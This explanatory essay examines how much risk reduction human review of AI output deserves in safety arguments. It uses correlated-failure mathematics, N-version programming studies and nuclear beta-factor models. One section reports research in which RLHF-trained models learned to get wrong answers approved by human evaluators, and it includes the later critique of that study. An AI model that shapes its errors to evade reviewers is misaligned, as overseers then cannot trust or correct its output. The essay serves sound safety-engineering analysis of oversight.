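# How Much Risk Reduction Can Human Review of AI Output Be Credited With? Measuring the Dependence Between Human and AI Failures

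## What does a safety argument claim when it counts on human review?

A safety argument, also called a safety case, is a structured set of reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Since 2024 it has also become a common way to argue that the most capable AI models are safe, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made safety cases part of their safety frameworks.

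One way to reduce harm from AI mistakes is to have a person check the output before anyone acts on it. A developer can count this check as protection in a safety argument, calculating the rate of harm by multiplying the rate at which the AI makes mistakes by the share of those mistakes the reviewer misses. It is easy to get that share wrong, and a reviewer who seems to remove nine-tenths of the risk may remove only half of it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes a general objection of this kind, that the safety case relies on human oversight without justification.

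The term "layer of protection" comes from older industries, where it means a mechanism that reduces risk by controlling, preventing or mitigating a hazardous event. Rausand's examples in *Reliability of Safety Systems* include pressure relief devices, fire walls and alarms with a defined operator response, so a person can be part of a layer. Rausand requires each layer to be independent of the others, meaning that it demonstrably has no potential to fail from the same cause as they do. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) glossary entry *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* adds that the layer must not be impaired by the event that starts an accident, which in human review of AI output is the AI's error.

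Credit is the reduction in risk that a safety argument attributes to a layer. Nuclear regulators already use the word of people: Higgins, O'Hara and colleagues wrote guidance for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on changes to the human actions that a plant's safety analysis credits. A miss is a review in which the person lets an erroneous AI output through. (Reviewers also reject good work, which costs time but lets no AI error past.) The conditional miss probability is the probability that the reviewer misses an error, given that the AI has made it, and the credit due to the review follows from it:

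risk reduction factor = 1 / conditional miss probability

A reviewer who misses one AI error in ten makes the harm ten times rarer, a factor of 10.

That reciprocal holds only under two conditions, which *Risk Reduction Factor*, a note from the engineering consultancy Kenexis, illustrates with a pump. A valve fails shut once in ten years, and three in ten of those failures end in a fire. An automatic shutdown that fails one time in ten cuts fires from 0.03 to 0.003 a year, a factor of 10. The first condition is that the cause of the hazard doesn't also disable the shutdown. If the shutdown takes its reading from the same flow transmitter that controls the valve, a transmitter failure does both. The second condition is that the layer prevents all of the harm. When Kenexis replaces the shutdown with a water deluge that also works nine times in ten, but leaves $50,000 of damage from a fire that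 would have cost $1 million, the factor drops to 6.9. A reviewer who catches an error after it has done part of its damage should likewise get less credit, but the arithmetic below ignores this and treats a caught error as harmless.

### The AI produces and a person checks

There are two quite different ways to put a person and an AI together, and much confusion comes from carrying numbers from one to the other. In the first, the AI writes the code, the report or the treatment plan, and a person checks it. Harm follows if the AI errs and the person misses the error:

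P(harm) = P(AI error) × P(miss given AI error)

Suppose the AI makes a serious error in 2% of its reports and the reviewer misses 10% of those. Then 0.2% of reports go out with a serious error. Multiplying the two rates is valid for any reviewer, because the second rate is by definition conditional on the AI having made an error. The independence assumption enters when somebody has to estimate that second rate without a record of how often reviewers miss this AI's errors. They may have only a figure from elsewhere, such as how often the same people missed junior colleagues' mistakes.

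Unlike a pump's failure rate, a reviewer's can't be stated on its own, because she can miss an error only where the AI has made one. "She misses 10%" is therefore incomplete unless we also say which errors she was looking at: wrong doses or invented citations, errors that people made or errors that last year's model made. For the same reason, calling her misses independent of the AI's errors makes no sense without a second set of errors to compare them with.

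The reference miss rate supplies the comparison. It is the reviewer's miss rate on comparable errors that did not come from the AI. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, puts the two rates together for software, where one party writes code and another looks for flaws in it. Ghanem takes the rate at which flawed code gets past the checker and divides it by the rate that independence would predict, which is the builder's flaw rate times the checker's miss rate on flaws that somebody planted independently of the builder. The builder's flaw rate appears above and below the line and cancels, which leaves

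coincident-failure ratio = conditional miss probability / reference miss rate

If the ratio is 1, the reviewer is as likely to miss the AI's errors as other errors, which is what independence means here. A ratio above 1 means that the reviewer and the AI tend to fail together. The ratio can also be below 1, if the AI tends to make mistakes that people spot easily.

Suppose the reviewer in the example misses 10% of reference errors but 40% of the AI's errors, a ratio of 4. Serious errors then get through in 0.8% of reports instead of 0.2%, and review reduces risk by a factor of 2.5, not the 10 assumed in the safety argument. In general, the factor is 1 divided by the product of the ratio and the reference miss rate. The better a reviewer does on reference errors, the more the safety argument can overstate the risk reduction. A reviewer who misses half of the reference errors can have a ratio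 of at most 2. A reviewer who misses 1% of them would be credited with a factor of 100, but if that reviewer misses 20% of the AI's errors, the ratio is 20 and the factor is 5.

Ghanem also insists that independence is a property of a particular pairing of reviewer and AI. The same reviewer may be independent of one AI but not another, so a ratio measured with one model does not carry over to its replacement.

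### A person and an AI look for the same hazard

In the second arrangement the hazard is already there, and the person and the AI both look for it. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, modelled a case of this kind in breast screening, where software marks suspicious features on an X-ray and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. In their "parallel detection" model the reader studies the film alone and only then looks at the marks, and a feature escapes detection only if both have overlooked it. So

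P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(person misses given AI misses)

The right-hand side has the same form as before. The difference is that the hazards do not depend on the AI for their existence, so the person has a miss rate over all of them, including the ones that the AI finds. That gives a full two-by-two table. Here it is for a person who finds 80% of hazards and an AI that finds 70%, on the assumption that their misses are independent:

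| | AI finds the hazard | AI misses it | All hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person finds it** | 56% | 24% | 80% |
| **Person misses it** | 14% | 6% | 20% |
| **All hazards** | 70% | 30% | 100% |

The most important cell is the joint failure probability, shown here as 6%. The coincident-failure ratio for this arrangement is the true value of that cell divided by 6%. The totals in the margins do not determine the true value, which could be anything from 0%, if the AI finds everything that the person overlooks, to 20%, if the AI finds none of it.

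*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes the independence assumption, applied here to cases with the same true answer, as an idealised setting in which neither the human nor the algorithm has access to the other's output. A team could arrange that for two parties who search for the same hazard, but not in the first arrangement, where the reviewer has to read the AI's output.

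### Radpour's multiplication

The 80% and the 70% come from Radpour (2026), *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, a short reply to *LabSafety Bench* by Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024). Zhou and colleagues tested AI models on laboratory safety, partly with 404 realistic scenarios in which the model had to name the hazards. No model passed 70%; the best, GPT-4o-mini, scored 67.85%. They concluded that the models of the time, now well out of date, were far from reliable enough for safe laboratory work. Radpour objects that this treats the AI as if it worked alone. People in a laboratory get tired and overlook hazards, and an AI that catches two hazards in three can catch some of the ones they miss.

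To show the size of the gain, Radpour multiplies. The person misses 20% and the AI 30%, so both miss 6%, and the pair finds 94% of hazards. For a tired person on a night shift who finds only half, the same AI brings the joint miss rate down to 15%. Both products presuppose independence. Keep the AI's 30% and vary what the person does with the hazards in it:

| Share of the AI's misses that the person also misses | Both miss | Multiple of Radpour's 6% | Risk reduction factor of the person's check |
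|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 1 | 5 |
| 40% | 12% | 2 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 30% | 5 | 1 |

The bottom row, where the person misses every hazard the AI misses, is impossible for the person Radpour describes. That person overlooks 20 hazards in 100 and the AI overlooks 30, so the person can overlook at most 20 of the AI's 30, or 67%. To reach 100%, the person would have to miss hazards they would have found unaided, which happens if they stop looking and assume there is no hazard whenever the AI flags none. The laboratory would then miss 30% of its hazards, up from 20% before it used the AI. Radpour names uncritical deference to wrong AI output as the most dangerous case, but the table of results has no row for it.

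Radpour's main claim still holds, though. An imperfect AI can add safety when its errors differ from human ones, even if some overlap. If the person misses 40% of the hazards that the AI misses, the pair misses 12% of all hazards, still well below the 20% that the person misses alone. The AI remains a net gain until that overlap reaches 67%. If people readily notice the hazards that the AI misses, the joint rate could even fall below 6%. Radpour also cites a study in clinical medicine in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. Such evidence doesn't depend on assuming independence, because it compares the person with the pair directly. However, the paper does not measure the overlap for laboratory hazards. It asserts that the errors of an AI in an advisory role are largely uncorrelated with human lapses of attention, which is plausible for lapses caused by fatigue but less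 obviously so for a hazard that is simply hard to see.

The 94% also assumes that the person acts on every correct warning, because it counts a hazard as found if either party finds it. Radpour concedes that the gain depends on this. In the two-by-two table, the AI alone finds 14% of hazards. If the person dismisses a quarter of those warnings, the pair misses another 3.5% of hazards, for a total of 9.5% rather than 6%. Strigini and colleagues built a second model for this problem, in which the reader sees the film and the software's marks together and makes the final decision. In their worked example, which uses invented but realistic figures, readers fail on 90% of the difficult cancers that the software misses and 40% of those it marks.

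Radpour and Zhou and colleagues are also partly talking about different arrangements. Radpour's AI is a second pair of eyes. Zhou and colleagues worry as well about researchers who ask a model to design an experiment and then follow a flawed answer; in their survey of graduate researchers at one university, over 10% regularly used language models for experimental design and details. There the AI can introduce a hazard that nobody would otherwise have faced, and the person's 80% on ordinary laboratory hazards is at best a reference rate. (Zhou and colleagues themselves recommend the better models only under human oversight, so the two papers are closer than their tone suggests.)

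*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides real numbers for a two-by-two table of human and AI errors. The researchers collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions related to AI oversight, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe, and took the most common answer of three raters as the human verdict. The unaided human verdict was wrong on 37.5% of questions, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was wrong on 34.7%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 13.0% of questions. Both were actually wrong on 22.0%, 1.7 times as many. The human verdict was wrong on 63% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, so adding it to Sonnet's answers would reduce errors by a factor of only 1.6, even if someone could always tell which of two conflicting answers was right. The overall human error rate would suggest a factor of 2.7. The researchers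 picked tasks that both people and models find hard, so these error rates are of little use for estimating those in everyday work.

Shi and colleagues also ran a condition in which raters first saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet. Overall human accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%, but the raters were now wrong on 79% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, which lowers the factor to about 1.3. The researchers caution that the comparison between conditions is observational, so it does not establish that the assistance caused the change. Still, someone who measured only the reviewers' overall accuracy for a safety argument would have seen a drop of less than one percentage point.

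## Why do a person and an AI fail on the same cases?

Shi and colleagues' unaided raters never saw Sonnet's answers, yet they and Sonnet were both wrong on the same question 1.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. The simplest explanation is that some questions are hard for everybody. When questions vary in difficulty this way, multiplying the two failure rates underestimates how often both fail, even if neither influences the other.

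### Some cases are hard for both

Eckhardt and Lee worked out the mathematics in 1985, for two programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Ghanem adapts it to one party that builds and another that checks. Let b(x) be the probability that the AI makes an error on case x, and t(x) the probability that the reviewer misses an error on that case if there is one. Assume that the two are independent on each single case: once we know which case it is, learning that the AI erred tells us nothing more about whether the reviewer will notice. An error then escapes on case x with probability b(x) × t(x). Averaged over all cases, in the proportions in which they arise, this is

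P(escape) = E[b(x) × t(x)]

where E means the average. The average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. The difference between them is the covariance, so

P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The covariance is positive if b and t tend to be high on the same cases, and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. A safety argument that multiplies the two average rates leaves out the covariance.

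Suppose that 90% of cases are easy. On these the AI errs 1% of the time and the reviewer misses 5% of errors. On the other 10% the AI errs 20% of the time and the reviewer misses 60%. In 100,000 cases:

| | Cases | AI errors | Errors the reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | 90,000 | 900 | 45 |
| **Hard** | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| **All** | 100,000 | 2,900 | 1,245 |

The reviewer's average miss rate over cases is 10.5% (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60%). If the reviewer's misses were independent of the AI's errors, about 305 errors would get through. Instead, 1,245 do, which is 43% of the AI's errors and about four times as many as expected under independence. Review therefore reduces risk by a factor of 2.3 rather than 9.5.

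The hard cases are a tenth of the work but produce 69% of the AI's errors, so most of the errors reach the reviewer in the cases she handles worst. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) explains the same effect this way: if one party fails on a randomly chosen case, that is evidence that the case is difficult, so the other party is more likely to fail on it too.

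Dividing the formula by the AI's error rate gives the conditional miss probability:

P(miss given AI error) = E[t] + Cov(b, t) / E[b]

In the example, a covariance of only 0.0094 adds 32 percentage points to the miss rate because it is divided by the AI error rate, 0.029.

A team would measure the 10.5% rate if it planted errors evenly across cases. If its reference errors came instead from junior colleagues who err on 2% of easy cases and 6% of hard ones, the reference miss rate would be 19% and the coincident-failure ratio would be 2.3 instead of 4.1. The share of AI errors that escape would still be 43%. A ratio means little unless we know how its reference errors were spread over easy and hard cases. Sorting cases into easy and hard piles and multiplying the human and AI failure rates within each does not fully solve the problem, because some cases in the hard pile will be much harder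 than others.

### Different methods can do better than independence

In Eckhardt and Lee's original setting, both programs come from the same kind of development process, so b and t are the same function. The covariance is then a variance, which can't be negative, so the programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to two different processes, such as teams using different languages and algorithms. Inputs that are hard for one process may not be hard for the other, so the covariance can be negative.

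In the example, review would reduce risk much more if the AI and the reviewer found different cases hard. Suppose one tenth of cases are hard only for the AI, another tenth are hard only for the reviewer, and the rest are easy for both. The AI still errs on 2.9% of cases and the reviewer's average miss rate is still 10.5%, but now only 6.9% of the AI's errors escape. This raises the risk reduction factor from 2.3 to 14.5, so the factor can't be calculated from the two averages alone.

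Strigini and colleagues applied this line of modelling to a person who uses an advisory computer. In their parallel-detection model the film reader and the software each have their own difficult X-rays, and the formula above carries over directly. Their second model, in which the reader sees the software's marks while deciding, needs another step, because her chance of failing now depends on what the software did:

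P(reader fails) = P(software marks) × P(reader fails given mark) + P(software misses) × P(reader fails given no mark)

In their invented figures for difficult cancers, the reader fails on 40% of those the software marks and 90% of those it doesn't, so the reader's overall failure rate is 40% plus half of the software's miss rate. If the software misses 40% of these cancers, the reader fails on 60%. Halving the software's miss rate lowers the reader's failure rate only to 50%, and even this assumes that readers don't rely on the software more once it improves.

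### Programs that separate teams wrote

Eckhardt and Lee were analysing N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program, the versions run side by side, and a majority vote masks the mistakes of any one of them. It works best if the versions fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether they do. As Ron, Baudry and Monperrus recount in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), 27 programmers at two universities worked without communicating, and each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before it was tested on a million random ones. The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a follow-up analysis found that a few kinds of mistake, mostly in geometry, caused most of the joint failures.

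Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Of the 69 resulting versions, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million random inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 115 inputs. They did so on 429, 3.7 times as many. Many of the failures came from one mistake. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many versions computed the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form an obtuse triangle, that circle is larger than the smallest one that contains them. Versions written in different languages by different companies' agents made this mistake.

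Voting still reduced the mean number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a majority of three. This is weaker evidence for the method than Ron and colleagues take it to be, because one very bad version accounts for 56% of all the failures and any two sound versions will outvote it. About 68% of all possible trios never failed, and the rest failed on 416 inputs on average and never on more than 419. This pattern suggests that voting removed nearly all the scattered mistakes but left a shared one, presumably the circle, almost untouched.

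*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a broader experiment. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 contest problems in five languages. The researchers discarded programs that failed basic tests and counted how many of the remaining tests each pair failed in common. If two programs each fail 4 out of 10 tests independently, they should share 1.6 failures on average. On average, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would produce, rising to 72% on edge cases such as inputs of maximum size. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if their failures were independent. When all five programs came from one model, the share was 24%.

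Their chance baseline treats every test as equally hard, so it can't separate programs that share a peculiar flaw from programs that merely stumble on the same difficult tests. For a safety argument the distinction hardly matters, since the covariance includes both. It matters more for anyone who hopes to remove the overlap by choosing a different model. That did help here, but no combination beat the best single model. (The models were mostly small or old ones, and the stronger of them had the more distinctive failures.)

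Two checks can both fail on a simple case if they rely on the same wrong information. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) reports that two computations on a satellite catalogue, written in different languages and with different data structures, agreed on seven published counts. Three of the counts were wrong, one of them more than fourfold, because both computations used the same misreading of the catalogue's status codes. A later correction, based on the documentation, still got two codes wrong. A reviewer who checks an AI's report against the same faulty manual that the AI used has the same problem. In the formula, b and t are both high on every case that the manual's error affects, however simple the case is.

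### The reviewer has read the AI's answer

The derivation assumed that failures are independent on each case. That is reasonable for programmers who never speak to each other, but a reviewer has to read the AI's output. Ghanem observes that when a person reads the machine's verdict before forming a view, her probability of a miss is no longer independent of the machine's errors. The AI often gives reasons for a wrong answer, and a reviewer who would have found the right answer alone may follow them. She can therefore miss an error even on a case she finds easy.

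A missing alarm can have the same effect. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, give the example of an operator who fails to react to danger because the computer raised no alarm. They object to the usual label, "over-reliance", which they see as a sign of possible misunderstanding. An operator may have good reason to trust an alarm that is nearly always right, but she will still fail with it on the rare occasions when it is wrong.

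Suppose that in the easy-and-hard example the AI's explanations raise the reviewer's miss rate from 5% to 10% on easy cases and from 60% to 80% on hard ones. The share of AI errors that the reviewer misses then rises from 43% to 58%. The AI's influence adds to the effect of difficulty, and a study of people who work without seeing the AI's answers measures only the effect of difficulty. The higher overlap that Shi and colleagues found among raters who had seen Sonnet's candidate answers is consistent with both effects, though their comparison was only observational.

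Models show a parallel effect when they check their own work. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Tsui in which 14 open models missed, on average, 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when someone else presented them. Because the errors were the same, difficulty can't explain the gap. People may not behave the same way, but the result is a reason to distrust a reference miss rate measured on errors that reach the reviewer in a different form.

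### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. Raters mark down the errors they notice, so training discourages noticeable errors more than those that are harder to notice. The reviewer later has to look for the errors that remain.

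This can happen without deception. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, 80 of them obvious and 20 subtle. Reviewers miss 5% of the obvious errors and 80% of the subtle ones, so 20 errors escape, a miss rate of 20%. If training removes three-quarters of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, 40 errors remain and 17 escape. The system is slightly safer, but the miss rate has risen to 43%. Someone who combined the new error rate with the old miss rate in a safety argument would predict 8 escapes, less than half the true number.

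A worse possibility is that training makes the remaining errors more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two small models of the time. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers took 250 questions for each task and paid people to judge answers from before and after the training: 35 people with three minutes per story question, and 10 students with ten minutes per program, who could run the code and write their own tests. Approval rose while correctness barely changed. To compare miss rates fairly, the researchers used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

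| Task and training signal | Errors approved before training | Errors approved after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, signal specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general human preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Because the questions are the same in both columns, harder questions can't explain the rise. The trained programmer model had been rewarded for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, and its faulty programs tended to pass the simple tests that evaluators wrote. These programs were also harder to read, and evaluators did worse on them despite spending slightly longer.

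Later work has cast doubt on how far this reflects normal training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The model that assigned the rewards never saw the story. The trained model could therefore improve only by sounding plausible. Chandna and colleagues reran the version of the experiment that used general human preferences, with a newer model and the full stories, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model with the shortened stories, it learned little but showed no sign of gaining reward at the expense of accuracy.

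Wen and colleagues defend the set-up in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They say that truncation is common when computing power is limited, and that hiding the story imitates raters who have no time to check a long source. Some raters do work that way, but the comparison hardly fits a model that can't see the story it has to answer questions about.

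Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. They found truncation in roughly a third of the programming problems as well, but would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of that result. So people did miss more errors from these particular trained models, but the size of the effect under ordinary training is unknown. Chandna and colleagues also do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. A miss rate used to estimate credit may therefore no longer hold after the model is trained further, even if the tasks and reviewers stay the same.

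### Errors that survive several checks are the hard ones

Human review often comes after other checks. The AI may have tested its own code, or a second model may have screened the output. A second person may also review the output after the first. Multiplying all the miss rates together assumes that the checks are independent. Under that assumption, *Odds Law* (2026) shows that each check multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is correct by the same factor, so a few checks can make errors extremely rare. The paper leaves open the case of partly correlated checks.

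In the easy-and-hard example, 1,200 of the 1,245 errors that get past the first reviewer are on hard cases. So a second reviewer with the same abilities, who doesn't know the first one's verdict, will miss 58% of those 1,245 errors, even though the first reviewer missed only 43% of all the AI's errors. Together they let through a quarter of the AI's errors, whereas squaring the 10.5% average would give about 1%.

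Han works this out for any number of checks. Each error has its own probability α of getting past a check, and α varies from error to error. The share of errors that survive k checks is the average of α to the power k, which exceeds the k-th power of the average whenever α varies and k is at least 2. Each check removes errors with low α more readily than those with high α, so the errors that reach the next check are harder to catch. In Han's worked case a check misses 30% of fresh errors, and the correlation between two checks' verdicts on the same error is 0.3:

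| Check | Share it misses of the errors that reach it | Errors that survive so far | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2nd | 51% | 15% | 9% |
| 3rd | 62% | 10% | 2.7% |
| 5th | 74% | 4.9% | 0.24% |
| 10th | 86% | 1.8% | 0.0006% |

Assuming independence understates the surviving errors by a factor of 20 after five checks and about 3,000 after ten. Some errors may also get past every check of a given kind, and adding more checks of that kind won't catch them. If 2% of errors are invisible to all the reviewers, no number of reviewers can reduce risk by more than a factor of 50.

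Han's numbers come from theory and simulated data, and the model represents everything the checks have in common as one probability per error. But the selection effect doesn't depend on those details. It arises whenever some errors are harder to catch than others, and it applies to a person who reviews output after automated checks that tend to miss the same errors she does. Her miss rate on raw AI output will be lower than her miss rate on the output she receives.

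### Do people and AI models fail differently enough?

A person and an AI might find different things hard, which would make Littlewood and Miller's favourable case the normal one for such pairs. Students who learn programming from similar courses can be expected to share bad habits, but a language model learned in a very different way from any person, and it doesn't become bored over a shift.

There is some evidence that people and AI find different cases hard. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) took programs that people had submitted to a contest website before language models were in common use, and had 14 models write programs for the same three problems. They then paired programs and counted a failure only when both members of a pair failed the same test. On one problem, about 43% of the human programs failed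 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, compared with only about 2.5% of the programs from commercial models. Some groups of human–AI pairs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent.

On another problem, among programs that failed on average once in 100,000 tests, the two programs in a human–AI pair failed together 407 times less often than a single program failed. The reduction was 212 times for two human programs and 119 times for two AI programs, so mixing the sources was clearly worthwhile. But if the failures had been independent, the reduction would have been 100,000 times, so the mixed pair failed together about 250 times as often as independence predicts. Almeida and colleagues warn, however, that a single leftover fault can dominate the figures at such low failure rates.

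Here a person and an AI each wrote a program, and neither reviewed the other's work. The comparison therefore did not test two things that could make their failures overlap more in actual review: the reviewer has read the AI's answer, and the AI's errors may be the kind that reviewers overlook.

Whether people and AI failed on the same cases also depended on the model, even when the task and the people stayed the same. On the problem where commercial models easily passed the tests that people found hard, the smaller open-weight models struggled as people did, and their failures closely matched the human ones. Littlewood and Rushby point out that, for software in general, good evidence that diversity helps on average does little to establish how reliable a particular system is. Claiming a low overlap between the failures of a given reviewer and a given AI therefore requires measuring that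 pair on the work in question.

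## How do engineers put a number on failures with a shared cause?

Safety engineers faced this problem in hardware long before it arose with AI. A plant installs two pumps so that one can fail without harm, but both can stop if there is a flood or if a technician services both wrongly. This is a common-cause failure, in which two or more layers or components fail because of one shared cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, split the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, which is what the components have in common that exposes them to the root cause. When an AI and its reviewer rely on the same faulty manual, the mistake in the manual is the root cause and their shared use of the manual is the coupling factor.

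The nuclear industry led the way in modelling such failures, and its first guideline was the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) of 1975. K. N. Fleming introduced the beta factor at about the same time, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later published fuller guides on modelling common causes and collecting data about them. When engineers know of a specific shared cause, they model it explicitly. Rausand and Lundteigen give the example of two pressure sensors that both miss a dangerous rise in pressure because solids have plugged their shared pipe connection. The beta factor covers the shared causes that engineers have not listed.

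### The beta-factor model

Let Q be a unit's probability of failure on demand (PFD), the probability that it fails when something calls on it. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a unit's failures that also disable its redundant partner. It splits Q in two:

shared part = β × Q

separate part = (1 − β) × Q

Two identical units both fail if the shared cause strikes, or if each happens to fail separately. For small probabilities,

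P(both fail) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared part is 0.001 and the separate part is 0.009. The joint failure probability is 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0011. If the units failed independently, it would be 0.0001. The second unit therefore reduces risk by a factor of about 9, not the factor of 100 that its failure rate of 1 in 100 suggests. That factor can't exceed 1/β, however reliable the units become.

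Rausand and Lundteigen use a slightly different formula for equipment that stands idle between tests. A hidden fault becomes more likely as time passes since the last test, so the chance of a fault peaks in both units at the same time. This makes the term for separate failures a third larger, but the answer in this example is still about 0.0011.

Nearly all of that figure comes from the shared part, which limits what better units can achieve:

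| Change | Shared part | Both fail separately | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00100 | 0.00008 | 0.00108 |
| Halve each unit's separate failures | 0.00100 | 0.00002 | 0.00102 |
| Eliminate separate failures | 0.00100 | 0 | 0.00100 |
| Halve the shared failures | 0.00050 | 0.00008 | 0.00058 |

Eliminating separate failures makes each unit ten times more reliable but reduces joint failures by only 7%. Halving the shared failures reduces joint failures by almost half.

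Beta changes when the units improve. Halving the separate failures lowers each unit's failure probability to 0.0055 and raises β from 0.10 to 0.18, because the same shared failures now make up more of the total. An engineer who uses the new Q with the old β will predict 0.0006 joint failures per demand, a little over half the true figure. The same mistake is easy to make with an AI whose training has removed the errors that reviewers would have caught anyway.

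### Where beta comes from

The best source for estimating β is a record of failures. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, give an example with invented but realistic numbers for two power lines that supply a group of customers. In 12 years the lines had eight single failures and three double ones. Each double failure counts as two line failures, so six of the 14 line failures were in doubles, and β is 6/14, or 43%.

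Few systems have such a record, so engineers often score a checklist instead. The best known, in part 6 of IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, has 37 questions about measures against shared failures. Twenty concern physical design, including how far apart the units are and how much they differ. Ten concern people, including procedures and training, and the rest cover analysis and the environment. Each "yes" earns points, and the total determines β. Rausand and Lundteigen report that β can range from 0.5% to 5% for the logic that decides when to act, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for the valves or switches that carry out the decision. An older checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, allows values from 0.1% to 30%.

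These numbers all rest on expert judgement. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the IEC questions are ambiguous even to designers, that nobody has explained the scores, and that fixing one or two weaknesses may leave β unchanged. In *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat found 20 variants of the method, all of which need some expert judgement. Nine take β from failure data, nine take it from an expert's assessment of a system's defences, and two combine approaches.

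### More units and few joint failures

In the basic model, a shared cause disables every unit, so adding a third identical unit to the pair above lowers the joint failure probability only from 0.00108 to 0.00100. This is often too pessimistic, because a shared cause may leave one unit working.

The multiple-beta model adds a probability that the third unit fails once two have failed, and similar probabilities for further units. In one Norwegian version of the method, experts set the probability for the third unit at 0.5, which halves the shared part for three units. For six units, the shared part falls to 15% of βQ. With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, all six units would then fail through a shared cause about 1.5 times in 10,000 demands. If they failed independently, all six would fail once in a trillion demands.

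In the alpha-factor model, each alpha factor is the fraction of failure events in which a given number of units fail. For the two power lines, the alpha factor for double failures is 3/11, or 27%. This is lower than the β of 43% because a double failure counts as one event but two line failures. Mistaking an alpha factor for a beta factor therefore understates the dependence.

US nuclear analysts mostly use the alpha-factor model or a close relative. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1.1% of failure events in one class of motor-driven pumps disable both pumps of a pair, which corresponds to a β of about 2%. The figure is 1.9% for events that the database attributes to human action or procedures, and 3.5% for those it attributes to the environment.

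Even a national industry can have too little data. US plants recorded 164 common-cause events in 1997–2001 but only 13 in 2017–2020. The decline is good for safety, but Ma and colleagues warn that it makes the parameters increasingly hard to estimate.

Troffaes and colleagues consider a system of four units with 36 recorded failures, 35 of a single unit and one of two units together. Simple counting puts the probability of a quadruple failure at zero, which nobody should believe. Bayesian estimation avoids the zero by updating a prior belief with the data, but when joint failures are this rare, the result depends heavily on the prior. Two standard priors put the share of failures that disable all four units at 0.1% and 2.5%.

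Their remedy, robust Bayesian estimation, is to run the calculation for a range of priors and report the lowest and highest answers. The analyst sets the initial limits and decides how many single failures in a row would halve the upper limit for multiple failures. Suppose the initial range for quadruple failures is 0 to 0.5% and the analyst chooses ten. After the 36 failures, the range is 0 to 0.11%. That upper limit still depends on the initial 0.5%, and starting from 5% would give 1.1%. For the power lines, where there are joint failures to count, the method gives a much firmer answer, with a β between 36% and 41%.

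### Applying beta to a person and an AI

Engineers designed the beta-factor model for similar units. The NRC describes a common-cause group as components that are usually similar in ways such as mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. A person and an AI may have the same instructions and documents, but they have little else in common. They would probably score very well on a checklist that gives high credit for diversity.

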